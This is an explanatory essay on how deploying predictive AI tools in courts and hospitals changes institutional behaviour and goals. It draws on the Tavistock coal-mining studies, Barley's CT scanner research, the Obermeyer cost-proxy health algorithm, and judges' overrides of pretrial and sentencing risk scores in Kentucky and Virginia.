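# How deploying an AI system into an existing institution changes its behaviour and its goals

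## How institutions and the tools they adopt change each other

Courts, hospitals, public agencies and firms increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to predict, rank, draft and recommend. A system usually comes with results from tests on a fixed set of cases, run outside any institution. After adoption, its results also depend on whether staff follow its output, what managers reward, and how patients, defendants or customers respond. The institution may change too, as staff take on different roles and managers come to care about different things. Researchers call people, rules and technology that produce results together a sociotechnical system, to emphasize that nobody can judge one part alone.

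The idea predates modern AI. It comes from a 1951 study of mechanised British coal mining by Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had managed themselves and been responsible for the whole job of getting coal out. Mechanisation brought in the "longwall" method, which put many more men on one long coal face, gave each man a single task and left supervisors to coordinate the work. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that productivity failed to keep pace with the machinery, that men were leaving for the factories, and that absence among those who stayed averaged 20%.

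Bamforth had also found an exception at a Yorkshire colliery where he used to work. Miners on a new seam there had gone back to self-managing groups while keeping a higher level of mechanisation, and they had high output, low absence and few accidents. The same machinery could therefore be used with more than one way of organising the work. Until then, as Trist tells it, engineers designed whatever organisation the technology seemed to require, and employers tried to make up for any harm to the workers afterwards with better conditions or friendlier management. Trist proposed that designers look for the best match between the social and technical sides from the start, which later writers call joint optimisation. A machine that does slightly worse on its own may then be the better purchase if the crew around it works better.

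Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, applies the same principle to AI and warns managers that their rules take effect only to the extent that they become part of everyday practice. Users also use tools in ways their designers did not intend. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, similarly argue that people adopt, resist, adapt and repurpose deployed AI. If that is right, the decision to buy a system determines less about how it will be used than it appears to.

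### One kind of scanner, two hospitals

The best-known evidence that the same technology can lead to different arrangements comes from a 1986 study by the sociologist Stephen Barley. He observed two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, before they introduced CT scanners (machines that build cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays) and for nearly nine months afterwards. He wanted to see who made the decisions: the radiologists, who are doctors, or the technologists, who operate the equipment.

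*A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells what happened at Suburban. The unit started with one radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT scanning, plus two technologists who did not. Within three weeks they were solving problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began rotating through the unit. The technologists discreetly taught them and even offered interpretations of scans. The new radiologists, anxious about making a serious mistake, grew hostile and retreated to their office. From then on, the technologists made the routine scanning decisions.

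At Urban, by contrast, two radiologists knew the field at first, while the eight technologists came from other kinds of imaging. The radiologists gave orders without explaining them, sometimes contradicted their own orders, and took over the controls. The technologists could see no method in this and kept asking what to do next, which persuaded the radiologists that they were not trying to learn. The technologists gained some discretion only after the hospital had moved four of them out and brought in less experienced radiologists, and even then the radiologists stayed in the room and guided the work.

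Barley's comparison of the two hospitals is good evidence against the view that a scanner determines how authority is divided. It is weaker evidence that identical institutions diverge after adopting the same scanner, because Suburban opened its unit with technologists who knew the machine better than most of the doctors who later joined them, and Urban did not. *Same technology, different outcome?* later reinterpreted Barley's data. The most defensible reading is that the distribution of expertise mattered, but two hospitals are too few to establish how much.

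The computer scientist Rob Kling used the term "reinforcement politics" for a more general pattern in which groups in an organisation use a new technology to defend or extend the position they already hold. Typically, managers buy software to monitor their subordinates. The coal studies include another example. According to Trist, the regional board in charge of Bamforth's old colliery refused to let the research there continue, despite higher output, because self-managing groups would have shifted power at a time when the board wanted tighter control.

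Kling's pattern is a tendency that did not hold at Suburban, where the technologists had less formal authority than the doctors but increased their control over scanning. Someone planning a deployment can reasonably expect each group to use the tool to its own advantage, but cannot assume that the most powerful group will succeed.

### The ripple effect trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and social scientists, applied this older work to machine learning, the technique of building software by fitting it to data, in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They were writing for researchers who tried to make predictive models fair by adjusting the models. They argued that fairness belongs to a whole court or a whole hiring process, and they described five mistakes that follow from treating it as a property of the software. One of these, which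 they call the ripple effect trap, is failing to see that putting a technology into an existing institution has ripple effects, meaning changes in how people there behave and what the institution values.

One example is a judge who must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Without a risk tool, a probation officer makes a recommendation based on personal observation, and the judge forms her own view of whether the defendant will come back to court. With the tool, she sees a calculated score before she decides. She might defer to it because it looks more rigorous than her own impression, or resist it because she resents a private company's influence over her courtroom. Either way, the tool may change her standing relative to the other people in the process and her sense of her own expertise. Her behaviour may also change once scores become routine.

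The judge might override the tool or show automation bias. An override is a decision by staff that departs from the tool's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. Selbst and colleagues were describing possibilities, and there is separate evidence on how real judges have used such scores.

The other half of the trap concerns embedded values, meaning the priorities that people have built into a tool or an institution's routines, such as which errors count as worse. A court that treats a missed hearing as worse than a needless detention has such a priority, even if nobody wrote it down. Selbst and colleagues use sentencing as an example. Legal scholars recognise at least seven reasons for punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution, and these conflict with each other. A risk score measures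 dangerousness, which bears mainly on incapacitation, the aim of preventing people from offending by locking them up. If the score is the only number the judge sees, incapacitation may gain weight relative to the other reasons without anyone having argued that it should. The mechanism is plausible, but Selbst and colleagues present it as a potential consequence and do not measure how often it happens.

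The remaining four traps are framing (leaving part of the system, such as the judge, out of the analysis), portability (moving a tool to a setting it does not suit), formalism (treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness) and solutionism (overlooking that the best solution may not involve technology).

### Stated, trained and effective objectives

"The goal" of an AI system can mean at least three things, and they may not match.

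Suppose a county adopts a pretrial risk tool to reduce the number of people held in jail before trial. That reduction is the tool's stated objective, meaning the purpose given for it when the institution adopted it. The training target is the measurable quantity that developers built the model to predict or maximise, which here would typically be whether a defendant will miss a court hearing. The model can predict missed hearings accurately without reducing the jail population, because it only produces a score and the court still decides whether each defendant goes home, has to post bail or stays in jail.

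The effective objective is what the tool and its institution together act as if they were pursuing. It need not be anyone's intention, so an observer has to infer it from what they do. Coal mining again gives a clear example. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, describes a conventional longwall face where management paid the men who undercut the coal by the yard and the men who shovelled it by the ton. The cutters therefore did not much mind leaving coal behind for the shovellers to dig out, and the shovellers gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the next shift. About a quarter of working time at the face went on tasks that one group had created for another. Management paid for those tasks as well, so nobody had a reason to stop creating them. An observer who did not know the coal face's stated mission would have concluded that it existed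 partly to generate extra work.

If the jail stays full after the county adopts the tool, the judges may be ignoring the scores, they may be following scores that the county has set too cautiously, or officials may have quietly given up on the original aim. A full jail alone doesn't show which of these happened, so it helps to ask what exactly has changed.

### What exactly has changed

People often say that an AI system "drifted" or "behaves differently in practice". The phrase can refer to three quite different events.

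An institution's decisions can differ from what a model's test implied even when the model still returns the same output for the same input. Selbst and colleagues describe a developer who guarantees that racial disparity in treatment will stay below a certain level if the court uses particular cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. A judge who follows only some of the recommendations has in effect moved the cut-offs, so the guarantee may no longer hold. If she also departs from the tool more readily for some kinds of defendant than for others, the guarantee may be worthless. The people being assessed can cause a similar gap through reactivity, which means changing their behaviour because someone is measuring it. A performative prediction, one that changes the outcome it predicts, can also cause such a gap. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can set off the run that makes it fail.

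In other cases the tool itself changes, so that the same input produces a different output. Engineers may retune the model's settings or retrain it on newer data. With a language model, a manager can alter the answers considerably without changing the trained model, by rewriting the standing instructions that accompany every request. Sometimes the behaviour changes without anyone deciding that it should, through a feedback loop in which the tool's outputs alter the data or instructions that shape its later outputs. Herrmann notes that AI's capacity to adapt itself limits what managers can settle by regulation and can produce variation that nobody asked for.

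The institution's own aims may also shift, either slowly or suddenly. The sentencing example shows a slow shift, in which the measured value crowds out the unmeasured ones. For a sudden one, Selbst and colleagues imagine a community that agrees on a risk tool as a way to keep people out of jail, then elects a government that uses the same tool to keep people in jail. This is repurposing, the use of a tool for an end other than its stated objective. The scores could be identical and equally accurate before and after the election.

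The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one of these changes does little for the others. Retraining the model will not correct a judge's selective overrides, a better training course for judges will not undo a bad model update, and neither will affect a government that wants more people in jail. An institution can check whether the model has changed by running a set of old cases through the current version, with its current instructions, and comparing the outputs with the originals. If they match, the cause lies with the people, the inputs or the aims. The changes can also happen together, as when newly elected officials lower a risk cut-off and then have the model retrained on the decisions that follow. The sections below treat the three separately where the evidence allows.

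### Could the theory be wrong?

The term "sociotechnical" can be used to explain any outcome, because a tool's success or failure can always be attributed to how well the social and technical sides fitted each other. Trist held that economic performance depends on the "goodness of fit" between people and equipment, but this claim cannot be false where good performance is the only sign of a good fit. His account of why self-managing groups failed to spread has the same weakness. He cites managers who feared for their power, bonuses that divided the men and, at one point, a psychoanalytic explanation, unconscious envy of the innovators. Any of these explanations may be true, but none allowed anyone to predict which mines would keep the new system.

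Black and colleagues raise a related objection, that research in Barley's tradition observes that technology and social life influence each other without specifying how. The objection is fair and rules out many vague claims, but the theory still makes a real prediction if someone names the arrangement that matters and the direction of its effect before seeing the result. When that arrangement varies and the tool stays the same, the outcome should change as predicted. If outcomes depend only on the version of the tool, regardless of who uses it or under what rules, the sociotechnical claim is wrong for that tool.

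Trist and his Tavistock colleagues tested their hypothesis that self-managing teams suited longwall mining better than the conventional division into single tasks. They compared two coal faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 14 separate groups each had their own task and their own pay. On the other, 41 men shared all the tasks and split one pay packet equally. Absence was 20.0% on the conventional face and 8.2% on the shared one. Allowing for differences in geology and haulage, the conventional face produced 78% of its estimated potential and the shared face 95%.

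The authors concede that one pair of coal faces can establish the direction of the effect but hardly its size. The two faces also differed in both pay and the organisation of tasks. A second comparison involved two neighbouring teams under the same pay agreement, one of which rotated its men more freely between jobs. That team did better, as the hypothesis predicted, but it extracted only about 2 to 3% more of the available coal. Free rotation alone therefore seems to have contributed little, and much of the large gap in the first comparison may have come from the shared pay and shared responsibility. An institution that copied the rotation but kept the old pay scheme could well have gained little.

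Controlled experiments with software can separate such factors more cleanly. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people repeatedly played a game that tempts each player to betray the other, although both gain from cooperating. Each person played against either a human or a bot, and the researchers either told them truthfully which it was or lied. The bots were better than humans at drawing out cooperation, but this advantage disappeared when players were told they were facing a bot, even though the software was the same.

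The most specific prediction for workplaces comes from Black and colleagues, who turned Barley's observations into a mathematical simulation of how doctors and technologists build up knowledge as they work. In their model, the benefits of a new technology arrive fastest when expertise in operating it is balanced between the occupations involved. Because they built the model on Barley's two hospitals, its agreement with those hospitals doesn't independently confirm it. A hospital group that installs one diagnostic tool at several sites could test the prediction by recording how much the staff in each role know about the tool before the launch, then checking whether the sites where that knowledge is most evenly spread across roles benefit first.

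## Writing down what the institution wants and what the tool optimises

A hospital group can run a test like that only if somebody recorded conditions before the launch. Answering most other questions about a deployment requires the same kind of record, so the first task is to write a baseline, a short document finished before the tool arrives.

A county considering a pretrial risk tool would begin the baseline with its aims, such as jailing fewer people without increasing missed hearings. It would record who decides now (a judge, after hearing from a probation officer) and current results, such as the share of defendants detained and the share of released defendants who miss a hearing. It would also state which errors it tolerates, including how many needless detentions it would accept to prevent one missed hearing, and identify the exact variable the tool was trained to predict and the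 dataset it came from. Writing this down before deployment matters because, after a year of reading risk scores, court staff may describe the court's purpose in terms of risk and not remember that they once described it differently.

It can be hard to find out what a tool was trained to predict. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health-care organisations, sketches a conversation in which an analyst asks the head of a hospital team which variable the team's "risk engine" predicts. The team leader, puzzled, answers that it predicts risk. The analyst learns from the developer's promotional material that it actually predicts the patient's medical costs over the next year. She then asks which decision the score informs, and learns that the team uses it to pick out patients whose health is likely to get worse.

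### Predicting cost in place of need

The scenario is based on a commercial tool that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). US health systems used it to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The tool's stated objective was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year.

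The researchers obtained scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score.

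Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and across the range of scores they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but this did not help, because the bias came from using cost as the target. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs each year, so a more accurate prediction of cost would not have removed the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap in spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors,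 but their data do not separate them.

An ordinary accuracy check would therefore have passed the tool. Obermeyer and colleagues argue in their playbook that no automated check can reveal a wrong target, because a person first has to say what the right one would be. Statistics can then help with the choice. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method called AEquity. Its developers applied it to the records of only 1,024 patients to compare three targets that people had proposed.

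To see how much the target mattered, the 2019 team trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was less useful for anyone who cared mainly about spending, because its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the cost model.

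The study's best-known estimate is larger: removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. The estimate is a good measure of how unequal the original ranking was, but the retrained models are a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

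After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Retraining the model on an index that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer then began working on a version for future release. The 84% reduction comes from changing the scores on existing records, so it does not establish how much patients' care improved.

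According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), New York officials told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the tool, to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true but did not answer the regulators, who were judging the tool by patients' needs.

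There was some justification for choosing cost. The programmes were partly meant to save money, hospitals whose contracts made them responsible for the cost of care had an interest in reducing it, and much of the industry judged such tools by how well they predicted spending. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Avoidable cost would therefore have been a closer target even for a hospital that wanted only to save money. A count of chronic conditions is also imperfect, because it depends partly on whether a doctor has diagnosed them, and because the sickest patient is not always the one an extra nurse can help most. A baseline should record such gaps between the variable and the institution's goal, even when nobody has a better variable.

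US health-care organisations also have a legal reason to know which tools they use. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* describes a 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule that requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools used in patient care. The College found the government's enforcement plans unclear. A court later struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions, but the federal health department, HHS, announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections for race, age and disability.

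### One score, seven reasons to punish

A hospital can replace cost with a better measure of need, but no single variable could stand for all the aims of criminal sentencing. A reoffending score mainly serves incapacitation. Selbst and colleagues list six other rationales for punishment: prevention, rehabilitation, deterrence, education, retribution and restoration.

Suppose a judge is sentencing a 20-year-old convicted of a string of petty thefts and a 60-year-old convicted of one very serious assault. The younger defendant may well have the higher risk score. Incapacitation would then favour a longer sentence for the thief, while retribution would favour a much longer one for the assault. Restoration might involve repaying the shopkeepers, and the score contains almost nothing relevant to that. Even a perfectly accurate score could therefore be a poor summary of the court's aims.

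A sentencing tool is also unlikely to measure reoffending itself because, as Obermeyer and colleagues note, criminal-justice data contain arrests and convictions, and police watch some groups more closely than others. The baseline should therefore record the gap between punishment and reoffending as well as the gap between reoffending and arrest. Before judges see any scores, it would help to have them note which rationales influenced the sentence in a sample of cases. If they cite incapacitation much more often a year later, the court will at least know that the stated reasons for its sentences have changed.

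### What a threshold implies

Many tools produce a probability, and somebody has to choose the level at which staff act on it. That choice involves judging which errors are worse.

Suppose a hospital model estimates each patient's probability, p, of deteriorating overnight, and a team visits everyone above a threshold. Visiting a patient who would have been fine is a false alarm, with cost C_FP. Failing to visit a patient who deteriorates is a missed case, with cost C_FN. The expected cost of visiting is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of not visiting is p × C_FN. A visit is worthwhile when (1 − p) × C_FP is no greater than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

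p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Whoever sets the threshold at 0.2 is treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, because 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. This is true even if nobody has discussed that ratio.

Suppose the team is overstretched and raises the threshold to 0.5, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and that 100 patients each have a risk of 0.3. Under the old threshold, the team visited all of them, and about 70 visits were false alarms. Under the new one, it visits none, and about 30 patients deteriorate without a visit. If a miss is still four times as bad as a false alarm, the expected harm has risen from 70 units to 120. The new threshold has changed the hospital's effective objective without any change to the model, because the hospital now acts as if a missed deterioration were no worse than a wasted visit.

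The team might object that it cares about its patients as much as ever. When staff are scarce, false alarms do more harm because each wasted visit takes time from somebody who needs it, so a higher threshold may be the best the team can do. The baseline should therefore record both the threshold and why the hospital chose it. If the hospital raised the threshold because it was short of nurses, managers can lower it again when they hire more.

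The formula also assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that a visit prevents the harm. If visits prevent only half of it, failing to visit does half as much harm, and the threshold should rise from 0.2 to about 0.33. Percentile cut-offs, like those in the care-management programme, instead fix how many people qualify, so if the whole population becomes sicker, the hospital turns away sicker people without anyone deciding that it should.

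The two kinds of error often affect different people. Selbst and colleagues contrast software that screens job applications, where a false positive gives the employer a little extra work, with criminal justice, where a false positive can keep someone locked up. An institution that estimates only the consequences for itself will tend to set its thresholds in its own favour.

### When aims conflict or nobody will state them

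So far we have assumed that everyone in the institution agrees on how bad each kind of error is, but they may not. Nurses might consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of 0.1, while managers might consider it twice as bad, which implies 0.33. Averaging the two would give a threshold that neither group supports. It is more useful to write down both ratios, who chose between them and why.

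Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, argue that people affected by a model should be able to see which values it contains and contest them. They also report an objection to writing values down first. JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves hold that people cannot identify a value in advance and then simply apply it, because they work out what it requires as they deal with particular situations. These researchers would treat values as hypotheses instead. This is a good argument against treating the baseline as final, but not against having one, because an institution can revise the document as it learns, provided it dates each version and keeps the old ones.

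Unstated aims are harder to write down. Few courts would publish the number of needless detentions they accept for each missed hearing they prevent. An institution's existing decisions offer some evidence of its aims. If a hospital ward already sends its team to borderline patients of whom about one in ten deteriorates, it is acting as if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm. Habit or fear of blame could produce the same pattern, so the ratio describes the objective the ward acts on before the tool arrives, which staff may reject once they see it.

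### Deciding not to deploy

Writing the baseline may reveal that the institution should not buy the tool. Selbst and colleagues consider this likely when people still dispute what a fair outcome would be, or when the setting is too complex to model adequately. If the stakes are also high, they advise studying what might happen before introducing anything. In a 2020 commentary reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus see another warning sign when earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people strategically changed their behaviour.

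If defendants miss hearings because they cannot afford the journey, a model that predicts missed hearings would largely be identifying people without money. A simpler solution may be for the county to pay their bus fares.

Declining a tool, however, leaves current practice in place, along with its errors. *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, a Brookings article drawing on the health-care study, argues that a biased algorithm may be easier to correct than biased people. The care-management case gives this some support. Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, yet the patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Changing the training target made far more difference. It is therefore sensible to compare the tool with both current practice and the best other use of the money, which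 is easier to do honestly before anyone has signed a contract.

### A published framework for comparison

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for police, courts, prisons and community organisations. Before considering any product, an agency defines the problem in measurable terms, explains how AI would solve it better than the alternatives, and decides how large an improvement would justify the expense. If it cannot do this, the Council advises it to pause. The agency later pilots the tool, comparing it with existing practice, and reassesses it if anyone wants to use it for something new.

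The framework handles the choice not to deploy better than a simple baseline does. It screens out certain uses, such as detention decisions without the possibility of substantial human review, unless the agency can remove the danger. It then classifies the remaining tools by risk and opportunity. Where risk is substantial and opportunity is low, the recommendation is "generally avoid". The Council on Criminal Justice suggests that "substantial" risk could begin at 4 on a ten-point scale, rather than at 6 as in an even split. The lower threshold gives more weight to avoiding a missed danger than to avoiding an unnecessary precaution.

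The framework's main steps are weaker on the training target and the relative harm of different errors. An agency could define its problem well, choose sensible measures of success and still not notice that the vendor had trained the model to predict arrests. The steps include checking whether errors could cause serious harm, but not deciding how many false alarms the agency would accept to avoid one miss. An agency using the framework should add entries for the training target and for this trade-off.

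There is little evidence yet on whether following the framework leads to better decisions. The three worked examples in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), on police reports, public defence and prison classification, are hypothetical. Limited capacity also makes the framework harder to follow. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) warns that thousands of under-resourced agencies lack the expertise to evaluate these tools rigorously, while vendors market to them directly. But an agency needs no technical training to ask a vendor which variable its model predicts, and if it gets no clear answer, it has good reason to wait before adopting the tool.

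## Estimating how far staff will ignore or override the tool

Even when a vendor names a sensible variable, the agency doesn't know whether its staff will act on the scores. Forecasts of a tool's benefits often leave this out. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated letting an algorithm choose which defendants to hold before trial, and estimated that crime could fall by up to 24% with no increase in the jail population. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that most such studies assume the algorithm replaces the person who decides. In practice it usually advises a judge, who can overrule it. Where researchers have followed real courts, decisions changed much less than they would have if judges had always followed the tool.

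### A default that Kentucky judges mostly declined

Kentucky's incarcerated population grew sharply between 2000 and 2010. In June 2011, the state tried to reduce it through House Bill 463, which required judges to consider a pretrial risk score when setting bail. The law also made release without money bail the default for every defendant with a low or moderate score.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes the procedure. A court officer interviewed the defendant and filled in a checklist, mostly about criminal history, which produced a total between 0 and 24. Totals up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. Within a day of the defendant's arrival at the jail, the officer telephoned a judge, who decided in a few minutes. A judge who departed from the default had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight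 risk" were enough.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges granted release without money bail to 29% of defendants at the first bail-setting. If they had always followed the default, the figure would have been 90%. The law initially raised such releases by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept's 2020 report on her study, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Judges "were going back to their prior ways", Stevenson told the outlet. An evaluation that stopped after six months would have greatly overstated the law's success, which is one reason short trials mislead.

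The resistance is less surprising given how judges were already setting bail. Before the law, according to Albright, they released 32% of defendants without money bail. A default that matched this practice would have applied to scores below 4, but the legislature set the cutoff at 14. Following the default would have meant nearly tripling a rate that judges presumably considered roughly right. Officials could have calculated this gap from old case files before the law took effect.

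It also helps to separate how often staff agree with a tool from how much the tool changes what they do. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants in Albright's data, which run to June 2013, judges had released 31% without money bail before the law, and the law added about 15 points. They then agreed with the default in roughly 46% of these cases, but would have reached the same decision in 31% anyway. Full compliance would have meant a rise of 69 points, so the law achieved a little over a fifth of the change it recommended. (Stevenson's 29% is lower than these figures suggest, probably in part because she followed the courts for longer, through years when the effect was fading.)

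### When the recommendation changed and the prediction did not

Kentucky judges could already see the risk levels before June 2011, and the method of calculating them stayed the same. The law added a recommendation about what to do with them. Albright (2025), in a revision of the same paper, used this to separate the recommendation from the score, which people usually lump together as "the algorithm". If a recommendation only passes on information, adding one to a score the judge already has should not change the judge's decisions.

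After the law took effect, releases without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Some of that rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to consider them. To allow for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Before the law, the jump in leniency at that boundary was about four-fifths as large as it was afterwards, which implies that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After this correction, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

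A second check used people charged with misdemeanours (less serious offences) who had no risk factors. A judge could learn hardly anything new about them from a "low risk" label, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 points for them too.

Albright's explanation is blame. In the 2024 version's model, a judge compares two expected costs, both of which fall on the judge. Releasing someone is costly if that person then misses court or gets arrested again, so the expected cost is the probability of misconduct, p_m, times the blame that follows, c_m. Demanding money is costly if the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, so that expected cost is p_d × c_d. The judge releases the defendant when

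p_m × c_m < p_d × c_d

Suppose p_m is 0.2 and c_m is 10, while p_d is 0.5 and c_d is 3. The judge's expected cost is 2 for release and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge requires money bail. Suppose a recommendation to release then shifts half the blame to the legislature. The expected cost of release falls to 1 and the judge releases the defendant, although the estimated chance of misconduct is still 0.2.

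The results fit this account but do not prove it. Nobody measured how much blame judges expected, and the law also required judges to give a reason for departing from the default, so some may have complied to avoid having to give one. The period before the law was also short, at under three months. Still, the comparison establishes that an institution can substantially change its decisions by changing the wording around a score. An agency that tests only the score and adds recommendations at launch has not tested the recommendations its staff will respond to.

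### An even-handed tool and uneven overrides

Judges can create a disparity between groups by overriding a tool's recommendations more often for one group than for another. Suppose a tool recommends release for 60% of defendants in each of two groups, and judges detain everyone else. If judges override 10% of the release recommendations in the first group and 30% in the second, the court releases 60% × 0.9 = 54% of the first group and 60% × 0.7 = 42% of the second. Auditors would find this gap of 12 percentage points if they compared the court's decisions, but not if they compared only the tool's recommendations.

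Judges may also release some people whom the tool would detain. If r is the share the tool recommends for release, o the share of those recommendations that judges override, and u the share of the remaining defendants whom they release anyway, then

actual release rate = r × (1 − o) + (1 − r) × u

If u is 10% in both groups, the rates become 58% and 46%. The gap is unchanged because the extra leniency is the same for both. An overall override rate would hide the difference between the groups. If they are the same size, the court would report that judges overrode 20% of release recommendations, which is not the actual rate for either group.

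Something similar happened in Kentucky. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because a larger share of them had high scores. Albright found that they were actually 9.3 points less likely. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had received lenient bail at similar rates. The law then raised the rate by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants.

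The racial difference in the law's effect seems to have arisen mostly because judges who saw more Black defendants changed their practice less for everyone, not because individual judges accepted the default for white defendants and overrode it for Black defendants. When Albright allowed each judge's overall leniency to change by a different amount, the difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson had reached the same conclusion in 2018, when she found that the change in racial disparity vanished once she let each court respond differently to the law. This can happen because the share of defendants who are Black varies widely across Kentucky. It is below 5% in more than half of the state's counties and above 30% in a handful.

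Overrides can produce different release rates for two groups even if no judge treats the groups differently. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60% of each group, and judges release only people it recommends. Judges in county A override 10% of release recommendations and judges in county B override 30%, regardless of the defendant's group. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second have their cases heard in county A, the release rates are 52.8% and 45.6%. This gap matters just as much to the people in jail as one caused by biased judges, but the remedy is different. Teaching individual judges about bias would do little to close it, but it might help a lot to find out why county B's judges override more often. In Kentucky, nobody is sure of the reason. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places thought the recommendation gave them less political cover, though those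 judges might also differ in experience or in how competitive their re-elections are.

### Leniency to the young in Virginia

Staff sometimes override a tool on a principle they would defend openly. In the early 2000s Virginia began to use risk scores when sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to divert many low-risk offenders from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores influenced judges, but that judges departed from the recommendations "in systematic ways, suggestive of alternative objectives". They detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

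In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges paid attention to the scores. They compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off for diversion, who were much alike apart from the recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the scores did influence judges. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and they seemed to use it less over time.

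Age was the clearest reason judges departed from the tool. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave youth a lot of weight, but judges still tended to be lenient with young defendants. Relative to older defendants, the tool raised their chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12%. In a simulation of full compliance, the increases were 15 percentage points and 53%.

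The judges' leniency toward high-risk young people would have been a mistake if incapacitation were the only purpose of sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so this leniency probably led to further crimes. But the tool counted youth as a reason for prison, while courts have long treated it as a reason for lighter punishment because they consider young people less culpable.

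If Virginia's judges had been lenient to young defendants because they misjudged the risk of reoffending, the scores should have corrected the mistake, but the judges remained lenient after receiving them. They may have doubted the scores, with some justification, since even the researchers' own improved model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. General doubt, however, would lead judges to disregard scores for defendants of every age. Leniency concentrated on the young, in line with an old legal tradition, looks more like a second aim. If so, earlier studies that counted every such departure as a prediction error exaggerated how much an algorithm could improve on judges.

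The same freedom also let judges sentence Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is part of why racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had most influence. No recognised purpose of punishment supports this difference in treatment. An institution therefore can't tell from an override rate whether discretion is doing good or harm. It has to know the reasons for overrides and decide which it accepts. If Virginia accepts leniency to the young, it should write that into the recommendations and expect a smaller reduction in crime. If it does not, it needs a rule that binds judges, because they can freely disregard a score.

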